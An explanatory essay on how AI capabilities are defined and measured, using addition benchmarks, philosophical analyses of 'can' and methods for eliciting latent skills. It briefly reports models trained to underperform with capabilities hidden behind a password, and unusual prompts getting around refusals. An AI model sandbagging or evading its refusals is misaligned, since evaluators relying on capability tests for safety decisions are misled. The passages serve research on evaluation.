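# Defining and Measuring AI Skills and Capabilities

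## What a capability claim consists of

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do something, such as add numbers, reason about what other people believe, or write code that exploits a flaw in a program. Most such claims concern large language models, which continue a piece of text and which people apply to almost any problem they can put into words. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, start from a simpler case, an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Calling that algorithm capable clearly means that it finds the disease in patients who have it and raises few false alarms about those who don't. Because a language model has no single job like this, anyone who claims that it can add or reason first has to decide what would count as adding or reasoning, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide.

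The meaning of a capability claim matters because buyers and researchers use these claims to compare models. Safety decisions also rely on them. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, highlights capability evaluations as a way to assess potentially dangerous behaviours. A developer who releases a model on the grounds that it cannot help anyone build a weapon is relying on a capability claim. Forecasters extrapolate from past gains, which makes sense only if "can do X" means the same thing from one year to the next.

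### What a language model outputs

Before a language model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Another piece of software picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer A, made up of the tokens T₁ to Tₙ, to a question Q is therefore a product:

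P(A | Q) = P(T₁ | Q) × P(T₂ | Q, T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | Q, T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

So, strictly speaking, a model has no single answer to 23 + 34. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "57" and 0.4 to "58", software that always takes the most probable token will print 57 every time, while software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print 57 about six times in ten, even though the model is the same.

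Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its computations, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 for that token, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. Ordinary text contains little addition, so a low average loss is only weak evidence that a model can add.

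*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale of a training run by its parameters, computation and data. A scaling curve plots loss, or a test score, against scale. According to the survey, overall performance improves predictably with scale, but particular capabilities are often hard to predict. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Smaller models appear incapable of the task, and accuracy begins to climb suddenly once training passes about 10²² arithmetic operations. Researchers call this pattern an emergent ability and dispute how much of the jump comes from the choice of metric.

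People can change what the model does after training. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Prompting changes only the input text. One prompt in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) contains two solved sums, 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, followed by the unfinished line "43 + 90 =". The solved sums make the model likely to continue with an answer in the same form.

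A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the responses, so that different groups can give the same test to different models.

### From a sum to the words "it can add"

Testing the claim "this model can add two integers" requires choosing specific sums, such as 23 + 34, each of which is a query. There are infinitely many integers, so the tester must also decide which sums the claim covers and how much weight each gets. This choice is called the query distribution. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested leading models on numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 random pairs for each length. Pairs of one-digit numbers therefore carried the same weight as pairs of 100-digit numbers. If the numbers had been drawn evenly from all positive integers below 10¹⁰⁰, nine in ten would have had 100 digits. The test set has no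 negative numbers and never pairs a long number with a short one, though "two integers" covers both cases.

Whether a model is judged able to add depends on the queries, so the claim that it can add numbers is considerably stronger than the claim that it can add two numbers. Four openly available models scored between 98.5% and 100% on the simple additions in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models that add two numbers fairly well do much worse with four, as in 147 + 245 + 312 + 104.

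The tester has to word a query as a prompt before a model can process it. Bie and colleagues chose "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tried several other wordings, but none gave significantly better accuracy, and they argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on wording when the intent is clear. Benchmark writers rarely check whether wording affects their results. Jo and Wilson point out that each question usually gets a single hand-written phrasing out of the many natural ones, so the benchmark does not sample the different ways of asking it.

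It can also be unclear whether a change affects only the wording. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, so that a 7 might appear as a Y. They report that twelve models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% with ordinary digits and no more than about 7.5% with symbols. They argue that a system that had learned the rule of addition would pass both tests. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which set similar puzzles, describes them as requiring the model to translate the symbols and then add. On that description, a wrong answer may come from the translation, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it did. Yan and colleagues do report that, with symbols, the models also failed at the component steps of addition, such as carrying.

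A capability claim also includes background conditions, meaning everything that surrounds the model during the test. Bie and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with and without permission to run code. With code, it usually wrote a short program to compute the sum and did far better. The remaining errors occurred when it skipped the program or miscopied the program's answer. Whether this counts as the model adding depends on whether the code tool is considered part of the model. Even the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, affects results. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three.

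A success condition has to turn the text of a response into a pass or a fail. Bie and colleagues removed commas, looked for the run of digits closest to the correct sum, and required an exact match. If the correct sum is 1234, the response "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes under this rule, while "1 234" fails because of the space. The team is open about the rule's leniency, which probably has little effect on the totals.

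In other tests, the success condition matters more. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task from quantum mechanics that involves multiplying two strings of operators and tracking an overall factor. They estimated the length at which a model gets half its answers right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this length rose from 89 operators to 104 when they stopped requiring the factor to be correct.

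A metric turns many passes and fails into one number. Bie and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each length. Hou and colleagues used their half-success length for addition too, with tools switched off, and got about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short inputs, so an average over short sums would hardly separate models whose half-success lengths differ almost fivefold. The team also made smaller measurement decisions, such as putting ten sums into each prompt and excluding batches of replies that its software could not read. The excluded batches made up as much as 9% of the total for some models, but counting them as failures would have changed the estimated lengths by at most 5%.

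A claim that a model "can" do something also depends on how much success counts as enough. Bie and colleagues conclude that current systems "remain stubbornly bad at basic arithmetic", and they note failures even on two- and three-digit numbers. *Semantic Deception* treats sums of up to five digits as very simple for language models. Both length studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools. In one, its accuracy falls well below 100% before the numbers reach a hundred digits; in the other, it still gets half its sums right at 344 digits. These results are compatible, since accuracy may slip early and then decline slowly, but the prompts differed too much for a close comparison. A tester who expects the reliability of a pocket calculator will say that this model cannot add, while one who expects roughly what a careful person manages on paper may well say that it can. These models date from 2025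 and newer ones may do better, but testers would still have to make the same decisions about them.

### Task, skill, capability and performance

Everyday talk confuses tasks, skills, capabilities and performance. A task is a kind of problem that people set for a model, such as adding two integers. A skill is a component that several tasks share. For example, carrying a one to the next column is used in adding two numbers, adding four numbers and long multiplication. A single query can also require more than one skill, as in Jo and Wilson's example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions and to a stated standard. Performance is what the model did on a particular occasion.

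Performance can fall short of capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several reasons why a model may fail a single item: an unlucky random draw, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misreads the answer. Anwar and colleagues add that a model may misunderstand what the tester wants, and that fine-tuning for safety can suppress a capability that the model still has. A low benchmark score does not distinguish between these causes. Performance can also overstate capability, for instance when a model repeats a sum from its training text. Psychologists and linguists use the word "competence" for the ability behind performance. A capability claim is nearly always meant as a claim about competence, but the evidence for it is performance.

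### How researchers settle such claims

Anwar and colleagues argue that researchers make this inference informally, concluding that a model has or lacks a capability when it does well or badly on tasks that supposedly require it. The conclusion depends heavily on which samples they happen to choose. The survey gives the example of theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people know or believe, where studies using different samples reached different conclusions about language models. Researchers then try to settle the conflict by informal argument. They may present a surprising failure to show that the capability is not robust, or explain away a success by pointing to a peculiarity in the test, such as a shortcut that gives the right answer without requiring the capability.

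Work on addition has followed a similar course. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one holding that models develop procedures resembling an algorithm and the other that they match patterns. Yan and colleagues side with pattern matching, partly because some smaller models got A + B right and B + A wrong in about a fifth of 50,000 pairs. Bie and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors fitted one of two slips in ordinary long addition, either shifting one number sideways or mishandling a carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10. That looks more like a procedure carried out badly, although the team describes the models as neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional. The two studies used different models and sums, and neither set a standard in advance that the other camp had accepted.

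To make such disputes tractable, Anwar and colleagues separate three strengths of claim:

- The capability is completely absent from the model.
- The capability is partially present.
- The capability is robustly present.

Accuracy that starts high and falls as the numbers get longer is consistent with partial presence. A claim of robust presence requires more evidence, and how much more depends on whether "addition" includes invented symbols and hundred-digit numbers. Absence is the hardest to establish, because a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could always reveal a capability that earlier tests missed. Anwar and colleagues note that failing to find a capability by these means does not rigorously prove that the model lacks it. Yet safety decisions most often require a claim of absence, when a developer wants to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

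The survey gives three ways to define a capability: by the domain of inputs on which the model's outputs are correct, by a computation inside the network that carries out the function, or by a latent factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of scores across many models and tests. It does not choose among them, but recommends that researchers state, for now, which one they are using, so that differences in definition are not mistaken for contradictory findings.

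Two years later, authors were still supplying their own definitions of capability. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) says the literature uses the word loosely and defines a capability as a named behaviour of a model, which it reports with a grade for the strength of the evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* defines it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts capabilities into 14 broad domains with 91 subskills and says it makes no claims about internal mechanisms. All three tie capability to outward behaviour, though they differ in how finely they divide that behaviour.

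## Defining a capability by when a model would succeed

A definition that ties capability to outward behaviour must specify which behaviour would make a capability claim true. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start with a definition they call naive and revise it wherever it gives the wrong answer. Under the naive definition, whether a model has a capability depends on its response to one query under one set of background conditions. For example, a model given 23 + 34 can add if it answers 57 and cannot if it gives any other answer.

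### From one answer to reliable success

The definition has to require reliable success over a range of queries, because one right answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will start its reply to 23 + 34 with "57" about once in 50,000 runs, and by the naive protocol that run would show that it can add. The same goes for proving theorems or writing exploits, because UNIFORM has some chance of producing any finite text. Yet almost no capability claim should be true of UNIFORM. Harding and Sharadin give no figure for "reliably". They think the level depends on the capability, and for something like hate speech a developer may worry about a single success.

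One wrong answer is little evidence that a model lacks a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but gets some wrong when the room is dark or he is distracted. His performance varies with the conditions, while his competence stays the same. Language models' performance also varies with the conditions, often by a lot. Scores on many tasks rise when the prompt includes solved examples or asks the model to write out intermediate steps. Splitting the text into tokens differently significantly improved results on one well-known set of abstract puzzles. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function its parameters compute, a choice they call largely conventional, so they hold that the model already had the capability and the earlier test failed to elicit it.

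With both repairs, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X across the queries. They call this the orthodox analysis and suggest that people in machine learning already use it.

On the orthodox account of the word "can" in linguistics and philosophy, a person can do something if her doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her situation. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) object in *Agentive Modals* that this condition is too weak. In their example, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her claim is clearly true on the orthodox account, because nothing about her rules out a bullseye, but few listeners would agree. The version for models handles this case, as it does UNIFORM, because it requires reliable success. It has more trouble with success that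 is reliable but irrelevant to the capability in question.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. Or suppose the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 instead, and the model happens to print 57. Harding and Sharadin argue that in both cases the model is doing something other than adding, even though its output equals the sum.

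On their own, these prompts don't refute the orthodox analysis, because one works only for sums that come to 57 and the other works only occasionally. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns queries into inputs, so a tester could use a strategy that works out the sum first and writes it after the word "output". The model then succeeds on every query under a single set of background conditions. Under the orthodox analysis, any model that can copy a number from its prompt can therefore add, and can do any other task whose answer the tester can write into the prompt.

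Nobody evaluates models this way on purpose, but similar things happen by accident. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three simple rules could largely explain its scores. One rule was to accept any conclusion made up mostly of words from the premise, so that "the doctor paid the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer paid the doctor". When the team wrote examples on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT did worse. A model can also score well by memorising test material. Kıcıman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on causal reasoning in 2023 and found that it had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its correct answers on that set are poor evidence that it can reason about causes.

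Success through a shortcut is not always a coincidence, though. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or used a rule of thumb that gave the right answer on all of them, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he can detect forgeries. They call success a coincidence only if the shortcut and the capability would give different results in some possible case. A model could conceivably store the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. By this standard, it would then be able to add two-digit numbers, though perhaps not three-digit ones.

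### A stand-in for trying

To rule out success by coincidence, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about people, that someone can do a thing if trying would lead her to do it. On their account, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the queries, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at doing X.

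Being directed at X does the job that trying does in the human case. Harding and Sharadin use the word "trying" for convenience and leave open whether models are agents. What they need is a kind of explanation that people already give for things without minds, as when someone explains that a thermostat switched on the heating to keep the room at 20 degrees. Such an explanation is good if it correctly predicts what would have happened in other circumstances, for instance that the heating would have stayed off on a warm day. For a language model, the other circumstances are other inputs, which a tester can simply try out. This gives a test with two conditions:

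- Sensitivity: the output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters for X.
- Stability: the output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter for X.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 (sensitivity) and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" (stability). A model ordered to output 57 fails the sensitivity test because it still prints 57 when the question becomes 24 + 34. A model asked for a random number fails the stability test because it will probably print a different number after the rewording. The tester can also check whether the model is just following the order, by replacing the 57 in the order with another number and seeing whether the output changes to match.

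This test does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a model's answers were always one too low, so that it gave 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, however the question was worded. It would still count as trying to add, although it failed.

In the full protocol, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions. The tester discards outputs that fail a predetermined test of whether the model was trying, then measures the success rate among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, the tester concludes that it has the capability.

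Distinguishing how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries is useful for models that refuse requests. Developers commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of their replies, and the models then seldom produce hate speech on request. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this training makes a model try less often but doesn't affect its success when it tries. Part of their evidence is that unusual prompts still get around the refusals. They also argue that solved examples in a prompt make the model more likely to attempt the task, while asking for intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't separate these two effects.

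### Problems with the test for trying

A perfect adder would fail the sensitivity condition as literally stated. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters both numbers, but the answer is still 57. The condition has to cover only changes that alter the correct answer, and the tester has to know which changes those are. This is easy for addition, but in translation, as Harding and Sharadin concede, any change to the input may matter, which leaves no changes for testing the stability condition.

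The result also depends on where the tester intervenes. Suppose the tester is checking the strategy that writes the correct sum into the prompt. If the tester edits the finished prompt so that it tells the model to output 57 but asks for 24 + 34, the model prints 57, which reveals the copying. If the tester instead changes the query and lets the strategy write a new prompt, that prompt tells the model to output 58, and the model prints 58 and passes. The test therefore works only if the tester edits the finished prompt, as in the paper's examples.

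A model that multiplied instead of adding would meet both conditions. Its answer to 23 + 34 would be 782, which would change to 816 when 23 became 24 and stay the same when the wording changed. The definition handles this case, since multiplication explains those outputs better than addition does, but the two conditions don't require comparing explanations. Someone has to think of the rival explanation and then find queries on which it predicts a different output, as McCoy and colleagues did for BERT.

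Discarding outputs carries a bigger risk, because an unreliable capability can look the same as a failure to try. The earlier model answers 23 + 34 with "57" six times in ten and with "58" otherwise. If rewording the sum doesn't change these odds, the model's answers to two wordings will disagree 48% of the time. The model then fails on stability and counts as not having tried. A tester who considers the order of the numbers irrelevant would also have to discard the sums that some of Yan and colleagues' models got right in one order and wrong in the other.

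Discarding answers that change when a question is reworded can greatly raise a model's score. Suppose a model answers 100 sums. Rewording doesn't change 40 of its answers, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong. The other 60 are wrong and change with the wording. The model's plain accuracy is 30%, but discarding those 60 answers raises it to 30 out of 40, or 75%, even though their instability ought to count against the model.

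If the definition is read as an ordinary if-then statement, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, a model that never tries to do something counts as able to do it. A model that refuses every request would have every capability it refuses to show, and UNIFORM, whose outputs are not directed at anything, would have all capabilities. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't intend this. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and in a footnote they suggest reporting how often it tries. It would be better to include that rate in the claim, as in "75% correct on the 40% of queries it attempted", because a reader can't judge "75% correct when it tries" on its own.

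Harding and Sharadin present the two conditions as one possible way to apply their definition. They accept that testers cannot tell from outputs alone which explanation is best, and may have to examine the computations inside the model.

### Larry's candy and the model that never tries

Philosophers have argued about definitions of this form for more than a century. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the debate through G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if choosing to do it would result in her doing it. Later writers replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do some things without first choosing to. Interest in these definitions then declined, largely because of an example Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Someone offers a bowl of red candy to Larry, who has a pathological aversion to it. He would succeed in taking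 a piece if he tried, but his aversion prevents him from trying. The conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say that Larry can take the candy. Roderick Chisholm raised much the same objection.

Harding and Sharadin describe the equivalent case for a model, in which fine-tuning is so thorough that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the fine-tuning had removed the capability, but the conditional might still be true. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem, although they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. They point to a fix they could borrow from Mandelkern and colleagues if needed.

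On the repaired analysis, a person can do X if some action is practically available to her and she would do X if she tried that action. An action typically counts as available if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X, or of not doing X. Mandelkern and colleagues argue that someone with Larry's phobia could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so taking it is not available to him and he cannot do it. Availability also depends on what a person knows. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press the seventh button, which happens to be the winner, but we hesitate to say that she can win. She doesn't know that pressing it would win, so in the ordinary sense it is not available to her as a way of winning.

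Kittle replies that Larry may not know that he has a phobia. He could then deliberate, decide to take a piece and still be unable to try. Any added condition about what a person is able to try faces a dilemma. If the condition is inadequate, cases like Larry's are still counterexamples. If it is adequate, it already explains what it is to be able to do something, because in these theories trying is just acting under another description, and the "if" adds nothing. Mandelkern and colleagues had answered the worry about circularity by saying that they wanted to elucidate the word "can", not reduce it to other terms. That may satisfy a linguist, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, who needs a test that can be run without already knowing the answer.

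Whether the dilemma applies to models depends on what "trying" means. In the two-condition test, trying is a pattern in how outputs change with inputs. A tester can look for that pattern without first settling what the model is able to do, so the original proposal avoids circularity. Circularity is harder to avoid with the borrowed repair. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model will produce text that counts as performing it. For the query 23 + 34, one successful action is printing "57". Its availability is the probability that the model prints "57", which is just the model's success rate on that query, so trying no longer plays a part in the analysis, as Kittle's dilemma predicts.

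A simpler remedy is for the claim to list a set of conditions and require the model to attempt the task at some minimum rate under them. If no prompt on the list gets a model to attempt hate speech, then the model lacks that capability under those prompts. Whether further training would restore it is a separate question.

Other objections apply less well here. Kittle objects that enzymes and asteroids can do things although they cannot try, which counts against explaining "can" in terms of trying in general. Harding and Sharadin do not offer a general account, and their thin sense of trying does not require a mind. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a skilled golfer who misses an easy shot that he was able to make, but a definition that requires reliable success allows for an occasional miss.

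One of Kittle's examples even supports the proposal as applied to models. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music, so no single set of normal conditions is fair to both. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison between two models should likewise use the background conditions that suit each model best, provided the model is trying. Saying only that both models "can" do the task then leaves out the conditions each one needed.

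### Definitions that state the inputs and the score

Two formal definitions do without trying. One comes from the survey that separates absent, partial and robust presence of a capability, and it has the form

f ≈ g over A

where f is the model, g is the function that the capability consists in computing, such as addition, and A is a set of inputs, such as pairs of integers with up to three digits. The formula means that the model's outputs agree with g, at least approximately, on the inputs in A. To support such a claim, researchers would test a finite sample from A and then argue mathematically that the model behaves in the same way on the inputs they did not test. Such arguments often rely on a model's outputs changing smoothly as its inputs change. That is an awkward assumption for exact arithmetic, where a model may be right about 23 + 34 and wrong about 24 + 34.

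Under this definition, anyone who claims a capability has to say which inputs the claim covers. A model that has memorized every two-digit sum agrees with addition on two-digit numbers, whether or not reciting counts as adding. However, the definition cannot distinguish coincidence from capability inside A. A researcher could also choose A after the test to include only the inputs that the model got right, and every model with at least one right answer would then be capable over some domain. The researcher therefore has to fix A beforehand, and also has to specify whether ≈ requires correct answers on every input in A or only on most of them.

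Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) settle that last point with an average. In the paper that proposes their "Master Key Hypothesis", about transferring capabilities from one model to another, they count a capability as present when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

M is the model, q is a query drawn from a query distribution, and p is a prompt (instructions, perhaps with solved examples) drawn from a distribution of prompts for that model. The metric m might be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over both distributions, and τ is the level the average must reach. The result must also hold under small changes to the wording of queries and prompts, which resembles the stability condition. The definition has no equivalent of the sensitivity condition, so a model that had memorised the queries could pass.

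Averaging over prompts can reverse a conclusion based on the best prompt. Suppose a model scores 0.9 with one prompt and 0.3 with nine others. If all ten prompts have equal weight, the average is 0.36, so the capability is not present when τ is 0.5. For Harding and Sharadin, the single good prompt could be enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such a capability latent, meaning that prompting or a direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out. They call a capability absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

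### One model, several verdicts

An average over queries depends on each query's weight. For example, a hypothetical model that adds two numbers of equal length might have an accuracy of 0.98 with two-digit numbers, 0.90 with three digits, 0.60 with four and 0.20 with five. Let τ be 0.5.

| How the tester weights the queries | Share of five-digit sums | Average accuracy | Can it add? |
|---|---|---|---|
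| Each length equally | 25% | 0.67 | Yes |
| Each number from 10 to 99,999 equally | 90% | 0.24 | No |
| Each pair of equal length equally | 99% | 0.20 | No |
| As a shop's till might need them | 1% | 0.95 | Yes |

The averages are low because most numbers in the range have five digits. There are 90 two-digit numbers, 900 with three digits, 9,000 with four and 90,000 with five, so a tester who draws the first number evenly from the whole range, and then a second of the same length, will get five-digit numbers nine times in ten. If every pair of equal-length numbers has the same weight instead, pairs of five-digit numbers make up 99% of the test, and the average falls to 0.20. The row for the till assumes that 80% of sums use two-digit numbers, 15% three-digit, 4% four-digit and 1% five-digit.

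The model is the same in every row, and none of the testers made a mistake. Weighting each length equally, as Bie and colleagues also did, is a sensible way to see how accuracy falls with length, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model is right about a pair of numbers picked at random.

Whether the model counts as able to add also depends on τ. If τ is 0.7, the model fails under equal weight per length as well. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe τ as a baseline that the score must significantly exceed, which a tester might take to mean the score from guessing. The sum of two five-digit numbers can take 179,999 values, so even an accuracy of 0.20 is far above guessing, and by that standard the model can add in every row of the table.

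A domain claim depends less on the choice of weights. The claim "at least 90% accurate on pairs of two-digit and pairs of three-digit numbers" is true of this model however a tester weights the two lengths. The weighting of problems within each length can still matter, for example if the model does worse on sums that involve carrying.

Harding and Sharadin's definition has the same gap, because "reliably across the queries" also requires deciding how much each query counts. When a claim concerns a particular use, they would take the query distribution from that use, as in the row for the till. This works less well for a general claim made before anyone knows how people will use the model. For a capability such as writing malware, a low average success rate over everyday queries is weak evidence of safety, because someone can ask repeatedly and keep the one response that works.

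## Whether prompts, training and tools reveal a skill or supply it

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems with one prompt and 80% with a better one. Harding and Sharadin would say that the better prompt revealed a skill the model already had, since its parameters are the same in both tests. But a long prompt can contain instructions that solve part of the problem. Fine-tuning can produce the same rise, but it changes the parameters, so the skill may have come from the training examples. The difference matters for safety because anyone with access may be able to draw out a capability the model already has with one good prompt, while adding one it lacks usually takes more data, money and expertise.

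### Conditions for a latent capability

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models that write computer programs. In an appendix they count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. They give two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Someone can get the model to perform the task by prompting it, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, or by altering its internals directly.
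- The model is capable of some other task, and we know that it has to do this one in order to solve the other.

The team relied on the first condition in an experiment with 158 programming problems. Before each problem, the prompt showed three solutions to other problems, either all correct or all with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped only a little. The team concluded that, after the buggy examples, Codex was writing worse code than it could. They also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unfamiliar that Codex couldn't write good code after them, but thought this unlikely to explain much, since its training data contains plenty of bad code.

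The first condition is partly circular. Besides the methods it names, it allows any technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", which is the distinction the condition is supposed to help draw. It also gives no figure for "much less data".

GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems used to test Codex. After fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, mostly of public code, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT gave no better final result than training from scratch, although the models that started from GPT learned faster. Most of the skill therefore probably came from the code. The same comparison would be a useful check on other claims of elicitation. If a fresh network learns the task equally well from the same examples,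 the examples were enough to supply the skill; otherwise, the original model must have contributed something.

The second condition is harder to apply to arithmetic than it looks. Multiplying larger numbers by hand requires keeping track of partial products and adding them up, as University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* explains. But a model that can multiply four-digit numbers can't necessarily add, because it may not use the written method, and a tester who sees only its outputs can't tell whether it does. The network might compute the product without ever adding two numbers separately. Or it might add internally and still fail when asked for a sum, because nothing connects the internal result to the output. People also have skills like this, which they can use but can't describe.

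In practice, applying the second condition requires evidence about the model's internal computations. If a tester can get the model to print correct sums, the first condition is already enough to show that it can add. The remaining cases are rare but worrying, because a model might use knowledge while carrying out a plan even though no prompt gets it to state that knowledge.

### What a failed attempt shows

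Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A success therefore shows that the model has the capability under the conditions of that test, but a failure, as Anwar and colleagues warned, never conclusively proves that the model lacks it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have drawn latent capabilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

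Failing to elicit a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it, and the better the tester's methods, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it. If the tester's methods would find the capability 80% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. Testers rarely know this rate. A developer can also train a model to underperform. Hofstätter and colleagues did this deliberately, hiding capabilities behind a password to see which elicitation techniques would find them.

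### A model that can add and a prompt that explains multiplication

Suppose a model adds reliably but gets 23 × 34 wrong. A tester writes a prompt that explains how to multiply any two two-digit numbers using only addition. For 23 × 34, the model should add four 23s to get 92, add three 23s to get 69, write a zero after the 69 to make 690, and add 92 and 690 to get 782. With this prompt, the model gets nearly every product of two-digit numbers right.

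| What the prompt contains | What the model has to contribute |
|---|---|
| Only the question | The method and every step |
| The question and "work step by step" | The method and every step, written out |
| The question and the method | Following instructions, and addition |
| The question and the answer | Copying |

If adding "work step by step" to the prompt raises a model's multiplication score, the model very probably had the method already, because those words contain nothing about multiplication. A prompt that contains the answer supplies everything the model needs, since the model can simply copy it. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying has to exclude this copying strategy.

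The prompt that explains the method is harder to classify. Its instructions are the same for every pair of numbers, so the tester doesn't need to know the answers in advance. The model would also pass the sensitivity and stability tests, because its output depends on the numbers and not on the wording. It would therefore count as able to multiply under a definition that requires only some set of background conditions. But it can't multiply without the instructions, much like a child who can add and is following the written steps for the first time. It is more informative to say that the model can do long multiplication when the prompt includes the procedure.

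Who could write the prompt matters when judging how dangerous a model is. School textbooks teach long multiplication, so a model that lacks only the method is hardly limited, because a user can easily put it in the prompt. A novice couldn't write a prompt that sets out an expert's way of finding flaws in software, but could copy one that an expert had published. An assessment that leaves out such prompts may therefore soon be out of date.

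### Counting examples, parameters and bits

Several researchers have tried to measure how far a skill is revealed or supplied, instead of classifying it as one or the other. The simplest measure is the number of training examples. A few examples can be enough when the model already has the skill and training only has to indicate which skill to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The responses "4", "2 × 2" and "A simple addition problem" are all correct, and a single example can show which kind the task calls for.

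However, a single example can also supply something new. A model that has never seen a particular six-digit access code can learn it from one example, although the code was not latent in the model.

Another quantity is the number of parameters that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares training only a few randomly chosen parameters with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 20% before full fine-tuning and 80% after it, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would mean 77%. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

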